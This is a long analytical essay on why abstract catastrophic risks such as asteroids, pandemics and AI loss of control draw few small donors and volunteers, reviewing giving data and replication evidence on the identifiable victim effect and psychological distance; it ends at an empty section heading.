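# Why abstract catastrophic risks attract few small donors and volunteers, and what reliance on large funders does

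## Who pays to prevent catastrophes, and what needs explaining

An abstract catastrophic risk is a possible disaster of very large scale whose victims, date and form nobody can yet identify. Examples include an undiscovered asteroid, a severe pandemic from a virus that has not yet reached humans, and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Governments and a few wealthy donors pay for most of the work to prevent such disasters. NASA funds most of the search for dangerous asteroids, and research on keeping AI under control has relied for years on the fortune of one Facebook co-founder. The general public, whose gifts keep churches, food banks and animal shelters open, has contributed little money or time to this work.

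Campaigns about AI risk gained many supporters in the autumn of 2026, which is reason enough not to assume that public indifference to catastrophic risks is inevitable. But that indifference lasted a long time across fields that have little else in common. This seems strange, because preventing a disaster that could kill millions would seem to deserve a stranger's $20 more than a new roof for the church hall does.

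A small donor gives a cause at most a few hundred dollars a year, for example by sending a children's hospital $10 a month. Mass volunteers are large numbers of people without specialist training who give unpaid time to a cause, such as neighbours who clear a park after a storm. An astronomer who advises an asteroid-defence group for free is a volunteer, but not a mass volunteer. A field can have many unpaid experts and still have no role for volunteers without specialist training.

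Protection from a catastrophe is a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. A spacecraft that pushes an asteroid off course protects everyone in the asteroid's path, including those who paid nothing towards the mission. This creates a temptation to free-ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A country with no asteroid telescopes, for example, can rely on NASA's. Most charity is slightly like this, since a food bank also eases the minds of neighbours who never gave to it, but the benefit of preventing a planetary disaster is almost entirely a public good.

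### Concern, money and time

People who write about public support for a cause often fail to distinguish between caring about a risk, giving money to reduce it and giving time. Surveys measure concern. Americans can tell a pollster that monitoring asteroids should be a high priority for NASA without giving anything themselves, so a poll showing wide worry about AI does not show that many people would donate to reduce the risk. Few donations would not prove that nobody cares, either, because worried people may think the government should pay, or may never have seen an appeal for donations.

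Volunteering follows a different pattern from giving money. AmeriCorps (2025), the US federal agency for national service, reported that over 28% of Americans, an estimated 75.7 million people, volunteered through an organisation between September 2022 and September 2023. That was up from fewer than 61 million in 2021, when the pandemic had reduced in-person volunteering. These figures will soon be out of date because the Census Bureau released the 2025 round of the same survey on 1 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026).

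Even after the rebound, the volunteering rate was below its pre-pandemic level, as Gamboa (2026) noted for the Associated Press in *Points of Light to unveil new strategy*. The article reports that most Americans want to volunteer and that charities badly need them. Points of Light, a nonprofit that promotes volunteering, thinks the problem is connecting the two, and it has a $100 million plan to double the number of American volunteers to 150 million by 2035. If Points of Light is right, many more people would volunteer if somebody organised them, which would matter a good deal to fields that have never tried to organise volunteers.

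A charity can take money from anyone, but a volunteer needs a task, a supervisor and a reason to come back. A virology laboratory, for example, can easily use an extra $50 but has little work for an untrained volunteer. A shortage of volunteers is therefore weaker evidence of public feeling than a shortage of donations. The two shortages are still partly linked. GivingTuesday, the organisation behind the annual day of giving, found in its survey data that one American in eight had recently given money, donated goods and volunteered, and it describes them as the same highly engaged people turning up everywhere. A cause that fails to reach this group loses money and goods as well as volunteers.

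### Where the money goes

Americans gave an estimated $617.20 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), which summarizes a yearly study by researchers at Indiana University. Living individuals gave $394.2 billion, nearly two thirds of the total. Foundations gave $117.15 billion, bequests came to $62.19 billion, and companies gave $43.67 billion. The researchers derive most of these numbers from econometric models and tax data, and revise them for two or three years afterwards.

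| Type of recipient | Received in 2025 (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Religion | 151.58 |
| Human services | 99.50 |
| Education | 92.01 |
| Grant-making foundations | 79.05 |
| Public-society benefit | 72.06 |
| Health | 61.43 |
| International affairs | 33.02 |
| Arts, culture and humanities | 27.31 |
| Environment and animals | 24.57 |

(The column adds up to more than the total, partly because donors do not always claim a gift in the same tax year in which the charity reports it.)

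The national accounts have no category for preventing catastrophes. A group that works on pandemics or AI is counted under one of the nine existing categories, so the accounts cannot show how little such groups receive, though they do show which causes those groups compete with. The accounts also combine gifts from the very rich with everyone else's, so a poll is a better guide to what ordinary households give. In *Most adults have donated to charities this year*, a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about four in ten adults said their household had given to an organisation helping people in the United States, and 35% said it had given to a religious institution. Some 22% said their household had given between $1 and $50 in total so far that year, and even among households earning $100,000 or more, only about a third had given as much as $500.

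Small donors are numerous, but they supply a modest part of the money, and their number is falling. The newest figures come from the Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which pools records from the software companies that process charities' donations. The NonProfit Times' *Data* (2026) reported that people who gave between $1 and $100 made up 51.6% of all donors in the first half of 2026. There were 4.2% fewer of them than a year before, and they were the only group, by gift size, to shrink. The largest donors made up 2.9% of the total and gave 76.4% of the dollars.

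Sources disagree about how long the share of people who give to charity has been declining. The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy, which follows more than 9,000 households over time, found that the share of Americans who give fell from 50.9% in 2018 to 46.9% in 2020. The Generosity Commission (2024), an inquiry into American giving, wrote that as many as 20 million households stopped giving between 2010 and 2016, but it took that number from the same Lilly panel, so it is not independent evidence. *Charitable Giving* (Waters, 2026), a short piece for the Heritage Foundation, instead used the share of people aged 15 and over who gave at least $25 in a year. That share dipped in 2017 but had returned to its 2008 level, around half, by 2021. The British trend looks more like the Lilly figures. In the Charities Aid Foundation's yearly survey, about half of people had given or sponsored someone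 in 2024, down from 58% in 2019.

The decline has limited bearing on the present question because high prices hurt every cause that depends on small gifts. "Most of the people who give $50 are giving $15," the head of a New Jersey charity said in ABC News' *Nonprofits emphasize small gifts' value* (2026). High prices can explain why causes in general have fewer donors, but not why one kind of cause had hardly any to begin with.

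Any account of why the public ignores catastrophes has to fit the figures in the table, which show that people give large sums to causes that don't depend on a single named victim. Religion receives the most, education comes third, and health, which includes medical research, receives over $60 billion. A gift to a university's endowment rescues nobody in particular. A gift to cancer research may help patients who have not yet fallen ill, by means that nobody has yet discovered, and much the same is true of a gift to reduce an abstract catastrophic risk. International affairs includes famine and earthquake relief, where the victims are highly visible, but it receives less than a quarter of what religion does.

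### Four explanations

One explanation is that an abstract catastrophe has no visible victim. People tend to give more to one specific person than to unnamed or statistical victims, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The literature review *Quantitative biases (the ‘distorted altruist’)* traces this effect to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 remark that an individual life differs from a statistical one.

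Another explanation is psychological distance, which is how far away something feels in time, space, social relation or likelihood. A disaster that may strike strangers at some unknown date, or never, is distant in all four ways.

Economists explain why few small donors give by arguing that they get too little in return for funding prevention. Protection is a public good, so anyone can free-ride on it. A disaster that doesn't happen also gives donors little "warm glow", the private satisfaction they get from giving, apart from what the gift achieves.

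The last explanation is that the fields are at fault rather than the public, because specialists built them for other specialists, with money from governments and rich patrons, and never gave ordinary people anything to join, do or pay for.

The giving figures fit some of the four explanations better than others. Those based on distance, return and role easily account for gifts to churches, which are close to home, offer company and standing in return, ask every week, and have a job for anyone who wants one. The explanation based on the missing victim fits less well. Its defenders can reply that a churchgoer knows the family the collection is for, and that a research hospital can put a picture of a sick child on the envelope. This is partly convincing, but it works much better for the hospital than for the endowment.

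What would tell the explanations apart is how the public behaves in situations where they lead to different expectations.

| If the obstacle is... | A field that asks loudly | A disaster that has just happened | A field with one very rich funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| no visible victim | raises little, unless the appeal shows a particular person | sees money pour in for the people hurt, and little for preventing the next disaster | has few small donors, but no fewer than before the funder came |
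| too much distance | raises little, unless the danger comes to seem near or likely | gains money for prevention as well as relief, until memory fades | has few small donors, but no fewer than before the funder came |
| too little return to the giver | raises little, unless donors get thanks, company or standing | sees relief gain, while prevention still waits for the taxpayer | loses small donors as the funder gives more, however hard it asks |
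| no role for the public | gains both donors and volunteers | gains helpers only if it has somewhere to put them | has few small donors because its staff see no need to ask |

A prominent appeal would test the missing-role explanation, that few people contribute because nobody asks them, against the other three. If a plain appeal with no face, date or membership card attracted many people, that would be hard to explain unless nobody had asked before. If it failed, that would count against the missing role, but only if the appeal was competent, since bad appeals fail for good causes too. A correlation between asking and giving is weaker evidence. The NonProfit Times' *Asks, Awareness Spurred Giving In 2025* (2026) attributes part of that year's donations to requests, as its headline indicates, but charities first ask the people most likely to say yes.

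A fresh disaster is the best way to test whether donors neglect abstract risks because they see no victims or because the danger seems distant. Donations should surge under either explanation, but they should go only to the sufferers if visible suffering is what moves donors. If nearness moves them, some of the money should also go to preventing a repeat, because a second disaster now feels likely. Repeat giving matters too, because a surge of first-time gifts after a catastrophe is not evidence of lasting public support. The NonProfit Times reported that across American charities, only 11.3% of donors who first gave in 2025 had given again by the middle of 2026, while 90% of those who had given seven or more times in a year stayed.

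The effect of a rich funder is the hardest to interpret, because two of the explanations predict the same result, a field with a wealthy funder and few small donors. One is what economists call crowding out, in which a donor gives less because another donor or the state already gives. Small donors would see that a billionaire is funding the work and keep their money. The other is the missing role. Small donors would never be asked, because an organisation with a secure grant has no reason to hire a fundraiser. Only a field that has a rich funder and still appeals to the public can help distinguish the two. Several of the explanations could also be true at once, or one could hold for asteroids and another for AI.

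### What dependence does

Because few members of the public give, these fields depend on very few sources of money. Funder concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few sources, is high in American charity generally, where 2.9% of donors give three quarters of the dollars. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project's *Donations Are Up, but Donors Are Down* (2026) advises charities to recruit more widely so that they depend less on their larger donors. Yet 2.9% of donors is still a great many people with differing views and interests, whereas a field with one main patron has one set of opinions to satisfy. Such a patron may steer the field towards some aims and tactics by choosing what to support, which sociologists call channelling, and researchers may hesitate to criticise whoever pays their salaries. On the other hand, a single rich donor can fund unfashionable work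 for ten years without having to persuade anybody, and it is not obvious who else would have paid for much of the work on abstract catastrophic risks.

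## First explanation: people give to victims they can see

In his 1968 essay on what it is worth to prevent a death, Thomas Schelling imagined two news stories. In the first, a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with small change to pay for it. In the second, a state's hospitals will decline without a sales tax and preventable deaths will rise slightly, but hardly anyone gives money. The hospital deaths are "statistical" because an official could estimate their number but nobody could name the victims. Schelling wrote that a particular person's death arouses guilt and awe, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death".

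Real appeals have gone much as he imagined. When a small child, Jessica McClure, fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent over $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, pointed out that the same money, spent on preventive health care for children, could have saved hundreds of lives. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that people gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog adrift on a ship near Hawaii.

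The psychologist Paul Slovic later proposed a mechanism, which *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) sets out. People can pay close attention to one person in trouble and picture that person's situation, which produces feelings that prompt them to help. With many victims, they pay less attention to each and picture them less clearly, so they feel less as the numbers grow. Slovic calls this psychic numbing. People who face a vast need may also feel overwhelmed by how little of it they can meet, and turn away.

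Both ideas seem to apply especially strongly to abstract catastrophic risks. An undiscovered asteroid has no identifiable victim like Jessica McClure, because nobody knows where or when it will land. On Slovic's account, the number of people at stake only deepens the numbness, even though it looks like the best argument for giving. Campaigners therefore could not solve the problem by explaining the numbers better.

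### Four effects that often share a name

Writers on charity use "identifiable victim effect" for several different findings, which have different consequences for raising money against risks such as asteroids and pandemics. Suppose a hospital wants money to treat children with a rare disease. In the strict sense, the identifiable victim effect is that donors give more once they know which child will get the treatment. Giving more for one child than for eight is the singularity effect. Giving about the same whether the hospital has eight patients or eight hundred is scope insensitivity. Preferring to save eight children out of ten over eight out of ten thousand is the proportion effect.

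In the best-known demonstration of scope insensitivity, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Those told that the measure would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert et al., 2015) describes a similar pattern in aid for disaster victims, where people value each additional life saved less than the one before.

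This kind of insensitivity does not stop people from giving. The respondents offered a hypothetical $80 for even the smallest number of birds. If donors treat human catastrophes the same way, the size of a disaster that threatens billions may not bring it more money than a flood that threatens one town, but the insensitivity does not explain why it would attract less.

The proportion effect is harder to fit to the explanation. In the original 1997 finding, as Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe it, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The review *Quantitative biases (the ‘distorted altruist’)* reports a version with real money, in which Arvid Erlandsson and colleagues showed people an advertisement for polio vaccination that would save about 500 children a year. Each participant had ten Swedish kronor to divide among three charities. Those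 who read that polio killed 60,000 children a year in Africa gave the vaccine charity 3.50 kronor, and those who read that it killed about 500 a year in Botswana gave 4.30. But the two groups did not differ when asked how much they would donate of their own accord, and the review describes the replication evidence for the effect as mixed.

Some researchers once thought that this effect explained all the others. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested four possible reasons why a known victim might attract more help: she is more vivid; she is certain to suffer without help; she is already in trouble, which makes it easier to assign blame; and she is a group of one, so saving her saves 100% of the group. The study found strong support only for the last reason.

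If that is right, donors should want to prevent a planetary catastrophe, because it threatens everyone and preventing it would save the whole group. A defender can fairly answer that a $20 gift prevents only a minute share of the catastrophe. But then donors hold back because the gift seems futile, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can see the victims.

### The experiments behind the effect

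The effect of identifying a victim is hard to test on its own, because a name or photograph also tells donors something about the victim, and they may be responding to that. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by selecting a specific victim without revealing anything about that person. They gave 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards that let half of them keep the money and made the other half return it. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it just afterwards.

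Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea at shopping centres and the airport in Pittsburgh. They paid 234 people $5 for an unrelated survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families. In one version the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version revealed the choice. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The share who gave anything was 69.5% in the first case and 56.9% in the second.

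This finding comes closest in this literature to abstract catastrophic risk. The people a future pandemic will kill are undetermined in much the same sense as the family Habitat had not yet picked, although Habitat's four families already existed.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested how giving depends on both whether victims are identified and how many there are. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a drug that cost 1.5 million shekels in either case. Some students also learned the children's ages, names or appearance. The students then said how much they would give.

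| What the students learned | Average offer for one child (shekels) | Average offer for eight children (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Details raised the offers for a single child but made no difference for the group. Students offered nearly twice as much for the fully identified child as for a group of eight fully identified children that included the same child. These figures are imprecise, because each condition had only about 30 students and their answers varied so widely that the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The strange dip in offers for a child of known age may well be due to chance.

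In a follow-up with 112 students, participants reported more distress about the single identified child than about any other victims, which fits Slovic's mechanism. Kogut and Ritov then paid 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to give to one pictured child or to eight, with the donations going to an Israeli charity for children with cancer. The single child received 6.37 shekels on average and the group 3.22. The preference may depend on culture. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found that people from collectivist backgrounds were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight.

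Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found a discouraging result for anyone who raises money with statistics. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to complete a survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children about hunger in Africa. Half the letters showed a photograph of a little girl and told her story, and half gave facts about the famine. Before reading the letter, half of the participants also had a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example.

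Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 when shown the girl and $1.17 when shown the famine statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26, so the gap narrowed mostly because gifts to the girl fell. Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving the girl too much, so Small and colleagues ran another experiment in which some people instead read that statistical victims get too little attention. Gifts to the girl stayed low with either wording, at $1.00 and $1.37, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, a consultancy's summary of the paper. In a further experiment, just adding the famine statistics to the girl's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

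If these results are sound, people who work on abstract catastrophic risks are at a disadvantage because they have no identifiable victim to show donors. Explaining why that should not matter would not bring them more donations, and it would reduce donations to charities that do have a victim to show.

Hart and colleagues, however, noticed that the two Save the Children letters differed in more than whether the victim was identifiable. Only the girl's letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help. The other listed facts in bullet points and described whole populations, including adults, rather than one child. A donor might prefer the first letter simply because it was better written.

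### What happened when others repeated them

A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found that identifying the victim increased helping only slightly. The average correlation was 0.05, so identification accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect seemed reliable mainly for a single victim, especially a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for being poor.

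Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies in 2024 and found signs that positive results had been more likely to be published than null ones. After correcting for this, they estimated a correlation of 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. There was reason for doubt even without the correction, because one of the largest studies in the collection, with 12,802 participants, had found a correlation of just 0.004.

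The same team tried to repeat the Save the Children experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt on record and classes it as a failure. Identifiability explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. This also undermines the finding about the lesson, because the lesson can't remove a preference for the girl if people give no more to her than they do in response to statistics.

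Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's 112-student experiment online in 2019 and published the results in 2024. Of the 2,003 Americans who completed it, 1,835 remained after exclusions fixed in advance. The researchers used the original photographs of the children, slightly distorted, and replaced the Israeli names with American ones. Participants said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The average was around $3 whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not the children had names and faces. Participants' distress did not differ either. Only children with Russian names received less, which suggests that closeness to the victim mattered more than knowing who the victim was.

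That replication is evidence against the singularity effect, but it is also another example of scope insensitivity, because eight dying children should have attracted more donations than one and did not.

Hart and colleagues ran two experiments. The first, with 924 Americans, compared appeals about one poor mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, and one mother together with the millions. The second, with 1,085, adapted the Save the Children letter and removed the differences they had criticised, so that the two versions were identical except that one named a girl and the other referred to "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Neither experiment found any difference in feelings or in how much of a possible $50 prize people would donate. Willingness to volunteer did not differ either, though almost no other studies in this literature have measured it.

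### Are the replications fair tests?

Most of these participants were giving away imaginary money, which is easy to be generous with. In one condition of the 2019 replication, more than a third of people offered the full $5, so the scale may have hidden some real differences. But Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments also used imaginary money, and they found the effect.

A better answer comes from *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2024). In its two experiments, with predictions registered in advance, 3,671 participants made choices that determined real payments to themselves and to a child in need. In one experiment, the child either had or had not already been chosen, as in the Habitat letter. In the other, some participants saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph. Participants were no more generous to the chosen or pictured child. They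 had only two options, one selfish and one generous, so the design could have missed an effect on the size of gifts. But it should have detected a gap like the one in Pittsburgh, where more people gave something once the family had been chosen. Participants were less generous when they had to click a button to find out how their choice would affect the child, which many preferred not to know.

Another objection is that people paid to answer online surveys are distracted and hard to move. This cannot explain the results of *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014), which tested letters sent to 25,797 past donors to a charity. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger gifts than the letter about statistical victims.

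Defenders can also say that the replications differed too much from the originals. Hart and colleagues moved the famine from Mali to Kenya and asked about a prize that participants might never win, and Maier's team ran a conceptual replication rather than an exact one. Such a replication can fail even if the theory is right. But an effect that disappears when the photograph, the country or the form of payment changes is too fragile to explain why the public has neglected fields as different as asteroid defence and AI safety.

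Some newer or larger studies did find the effect. *Quantitative biases* describes a mailing across India, by Sudhir, Roy and Cherian in 2016, in which 0.24% of people gave after reading about one pictured woman and 0.09% after reading about four. *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (2024), a study by Rakefet Cohen Ben-Arye, found that meat-eaters gave more real money to save a runaway calf from slaughter when it was identified, but only when there was a single calf.

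The most recent survey of the evidence, a July 2026 working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, checked which findings about charitable giving hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. According to Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report. A related technique called "unit asking", in which a charity has donors think about helping one person before they decide how many to help, did hold up and raises more money. So thinking about one person may well affect giving, even though a name and a photograph do not reliably do so.

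The evidence suggests that the average effect is very close to zero, though particular appeals may have larger effects. The Indian mailing and the calf are hard to dismiss, but both tested an appeal for one sufferer whom a donor could help right away. Scope insensitivity has stronger support, and appeared even in the 2019 replication, which found no advantage for either a single child or an identified one.

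### From a weaker appeal to a missing public

Even if the original experiments were right, they would explain much less than Schelling's two news stories suggest. People who read only statistics about hunger gave 41% as much as people who saw the girl, and people in Pittsburgh gave 80% as much to a family not yet chosen as to one already chosen. On those figures, a cause without visible victims should raise about 40% to 80% as much as a similar cause with visible victims, and it would still have plenty of small donors.

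The Indian mailing supports the same point. For every 10,000 letters, the single woman's photograph brought in about 24 gifts and the group's brought in nine. Any charity would welcome more than double the response, but over 99.7% of recipients gave nothing whichever letter they got. The experiment cannot explain why, because it only compares two appeals from the same charity, and the difference between them has a small effect compared with whatever makes most people ignore either one.

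Laboratory experiments also remove most of the ordinary obstacles to giving. The participants in Pittsburgh had five one-dollar bills, a letter asking for some of them and an envelope to put them in. Outside the laboratory, someone who has never given to asteroid defence may never have been asked.

The explanation could still hold if charities compete for donations. If a household gives to only two or three causes and picks the most moving, a cause whose appeals are slightly less moving could lose nearly all its donations. The experiments cannot rule this out, since most of them offered participants a single charity. But universities compete for the same households without showing them victims, and in 2025 education received nearly three times as much as international affairs, which includes appeals for starving children.

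Another possibility is that the experiments understate the problem. The hungry people in the statistics are alive now, whereas the victims of an abstract catastrophe may not have been born and may never exist. None of these experiments included such victims, so the real gap in giving could be wider than the one between the girl and the statistics. This is plausible, but it changes the explanation, because donors would then be put off by doubt about whether anyone will be hurt, and a photograph would not remove that doubt. A campaign about AI, for instance, can put a named speaker on a stage, but it cannot present that speaker as a victim of the catastrophe.

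Governments pay for much of the work on these risks, so it also matters whether stories about single victims increase support for public spending. Hart and colleagues cite research by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare policies more strongly after seeing poverty presented as a widespread problem than after a story about one poor person. In an earlier study by Hart, readers of a news story likewise supported climate policies more when it described a threat to many polar bears than to one. The two later experiments found no difference, so the effect is uncertain. If Iyengar was right, a campaigner who found the perfect victim might raise more in donations but weaken support for public funding.

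### The hard case of medical research

Cancer Research UK is one of Britain's most popular charities, yet the patients its research may one day save are, in Schelling's terms, statistical lives. Like the victims of the next pandemic, they have yet to be determined.

Research charities' pictures of patients on posters and envelopes add little support for this explanation. In the experiments that found an effect, the person pictured was the one who would get the money. A child on a research charity's envelope usually will not benefit, because the treatment may be 15 years away. Hart and colleagues mention earlier work in which an identified victim attracted more help when she herself would benefit than when the money would go to a group she belonged to. If so, pictures should help research charities least.

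A malaria charity can show donors the kind of victim who drew the strongest response in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, a photographed child in poverty who is not to blame for it, and can protect children like her this year. If visible victims determined where money went, malaria should be a more popular cause than cancer research in rich countries, and cancer research should struggle to raise money.

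*Quantitative biases* attributes the popularity of cancer charities to how easily the disease comes to mind, rather than to identified victims. Most people in rich countries will have cancer themselves or watch someone they love go through it, so it seems important to them. Malaria disappeared from the United States around 1950, and few Americans know anyone who has had it. A donor whose mother had cancer does, in a sense, have an identified victim in mind, but the mother may have died years ago, and no gift can help her now. Her illness showed the donor that cancer is real, common and likely to affect the family again. An asteroid-defence group could not use a photograph to make its cause feel that close to donors.

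## Second explanation: distant and unlikely harms do not move people

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions two earlier surveys in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to ever die out. Most of those who did expect it thought it would take at least 500 years.

Anyone who believes that can sensibly give their $20 to the food bank instead. But the explanation based on psychological distance holds that distance weakens people's response even to dangers they accept as real, so convincing them that a danger exists would not be enough to make them give.

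### How distance might weaken action

The best-known theory of psychological distance is construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, distance in time, space, social relation or likelihood makes people think about an event more abstractly, with more attention to its purpose and less to practical details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is wondering what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

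This could explain the lack of donors only if abstract thought also makes people less likely to act. That seems plausible, because "a threat to public health" is less upsetting than a hospital ward that has run out of oxygen. But it doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, since someone who thinks about the purpose of a gift rather than the trouble of making it might well give more.

*Giving from a distance* (2013) reports that people were more willing to give to a charitable organisation when the people in need were socially distant or distant in time, but more willing to give to a specific person when that person was close. If so, distance should help an asteroid-defence group that asks for money for its general work.

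### Does distance make people think abstractly?

The published evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues found medium-sized effects of distance on both abstract thinking and behaviour. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and corrected for publication bias, the effect on abstract thinking fell to nearly zero. They also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced.

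Calderon and colleagues then ran new experiments in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined everyday actions and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The theory predicts that people choose the abstract description more often when the action is distant. The table shows the difference between the distant and close groups in standard deviations. Positive numbers agree with the theory.

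| Kind of distance | Close version | Distant version | Original effect | Effect in the new experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home just outside a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person much like oneself | A person of another age and gender, with little in common | No direct original | −0.27 |
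| Likelihood | A friend who will probably move house | A friend who probably won't | No direct original | 0.03 |

The original experiment on time had only 32 participants. In the new version, people who imagined acting next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than those who imagined acting sooner. The result for social distance was the opposite of the prediction because the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, and people chose nicer descriptions for those who resembled them. The effect disappeared when Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how nice the descriptions sounded.

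Defenders of the theory can point out that all four experiments used the same measure, which captures only part of what Trope and Liberman mean by abstraction. Most participants were students, and a year is far shorter than the centuries people imagine before extinction. But the participants did perceive the distant versions as much more distant, and in earlier tests the measure responded strongly when researchers told people to think abstractly. If distance has the general effect the theory describes, some of it should have appeared in these experiments.

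The problem extends beyond this measure. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (SIPS, 2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes repeats of 20 randomly chosen published studies, with samples 2.5 times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate.

So abstract thinking probably doesn't explain why distant dangers attract few donors. Distance might still reduce giving in some other way. Calderon and colleagues tested only how people think, and did not determine why earlier studies found such large effects on behaviour.

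### Does distance reduce giving?

The evidence for social distance is better. *Distance, awareness/consideration*, a draft review of barriers to giving, describes a laboratory experiment in which people shared more tokens with members of their own group. It also reports that the large charity mailing in India raised more when the woman on the flyer was Hindu than when she was Christian. In research by Law, Campbell and Gaesser, people thought less of a donor who helped a distant stranger instead of a relative or friend, and trusted that donor less in an economic game. Donors may therefore get less approval for giving to strangers than for other gifts.

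Social distance matters less for planetary disasters than for famine relief abroad, because a severe pandemic or an AI catastrophe would also threaten the donor's own family. These disasters still seem distant mostly because they may be far in the future or may never happen.

In *How far is the suffering?* (2018), Kogut, Ritov, Liberman and colleagues found that greater distance made people less willing to help unidentified victims but made no difference when the victims were identified. They ran three studies, the last with real donations, and either measured how distant people felt from the victims or changed it experimentally.

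If that result holds, abstract catastrophic risks should attract the least giving, because their victims are both distant and impossible to identify. But the result fits poorly with the replications of the identifiable victim effect. Kenya is far from the United States, so Hart and colleagues' American participants should have given more to the named Kenyan girl than to Kenyan girls in general, but they did not. In the 2019 repeat of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, Americans gave less to children with Russian names, even though identifying a child should have cancelled the effect of distance.

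### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that rare catastrophes give people no chance to learn from experience how to prevent them. He contrasts them with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have reason to take too much and together ruin it. Societies can learn to prevent this because they see it happen and can try new rules. His explanation does not depend on abstract thinking.

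He attributes their neglect partly to the "unavailability heuristic". People judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, so they overlook one that has no examples. He also blames mass numbing, in which sympathy fades as the number of victims grows. A third cause he gives is "underdeterrence", meaning that the threat of a lawsuit does less to make a company careful if the disaster would cost more than the company could pay, or would leave no court to hear the case.

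Underdeterrence may explain why companies take too many risks, but not why the public gives so little to reduce them, and it does not apply to asteroids. Mass numbing has the same weaknesses as the first explanation.

The most convincing part of Wiener's argument is that people lack examples to recall. Ease of recall also explains why people fear some very unlikely events, such as plane crashes. They overestimate how often planes crash because crashes are vivid and easy to remember. Under construal level theory, any unlikely event seems distant, whereas on Wiener's account it can seem close if people remember something like it.

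Gambling experiments show how people can come to ignore rare disasters. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, some participants chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one that occasionally brought a large loss. They took the risky option 79% of the time. When the rare outcome was a large gain instead, they took the gamble only 24% of the time. They seem to have given little weight to rare outcomes, whether good or bad.

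People also neglect rare dangers to their own property. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such dangers, notes that homeowners in flood-prone areas often don't buy insurance, and that building owners take earthquake precautions less seriously than engineers do. Flood insurance pays only the household that buys it, so free-riding cannot easily explain why people go without it, unless they expect the government to compensate them after a flood. If people won't pay to insure their own homes, it is less surprising that they won't pay to protect the planet from asteroids.

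The same review reports that people often overestimate a danger after a catastrophe. Wiener's argument therefore implies that a disaster will increase support for preventing another one, at least while people remember it. But Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, does not think societies can rely on this, because they can learn from regional catastrophes but not from one that ends civilisation. He concludes that the case for precautions is strongest for the most extreme risks, provided the precautions do not create a catastrophe of their own.

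### What people think about extinction

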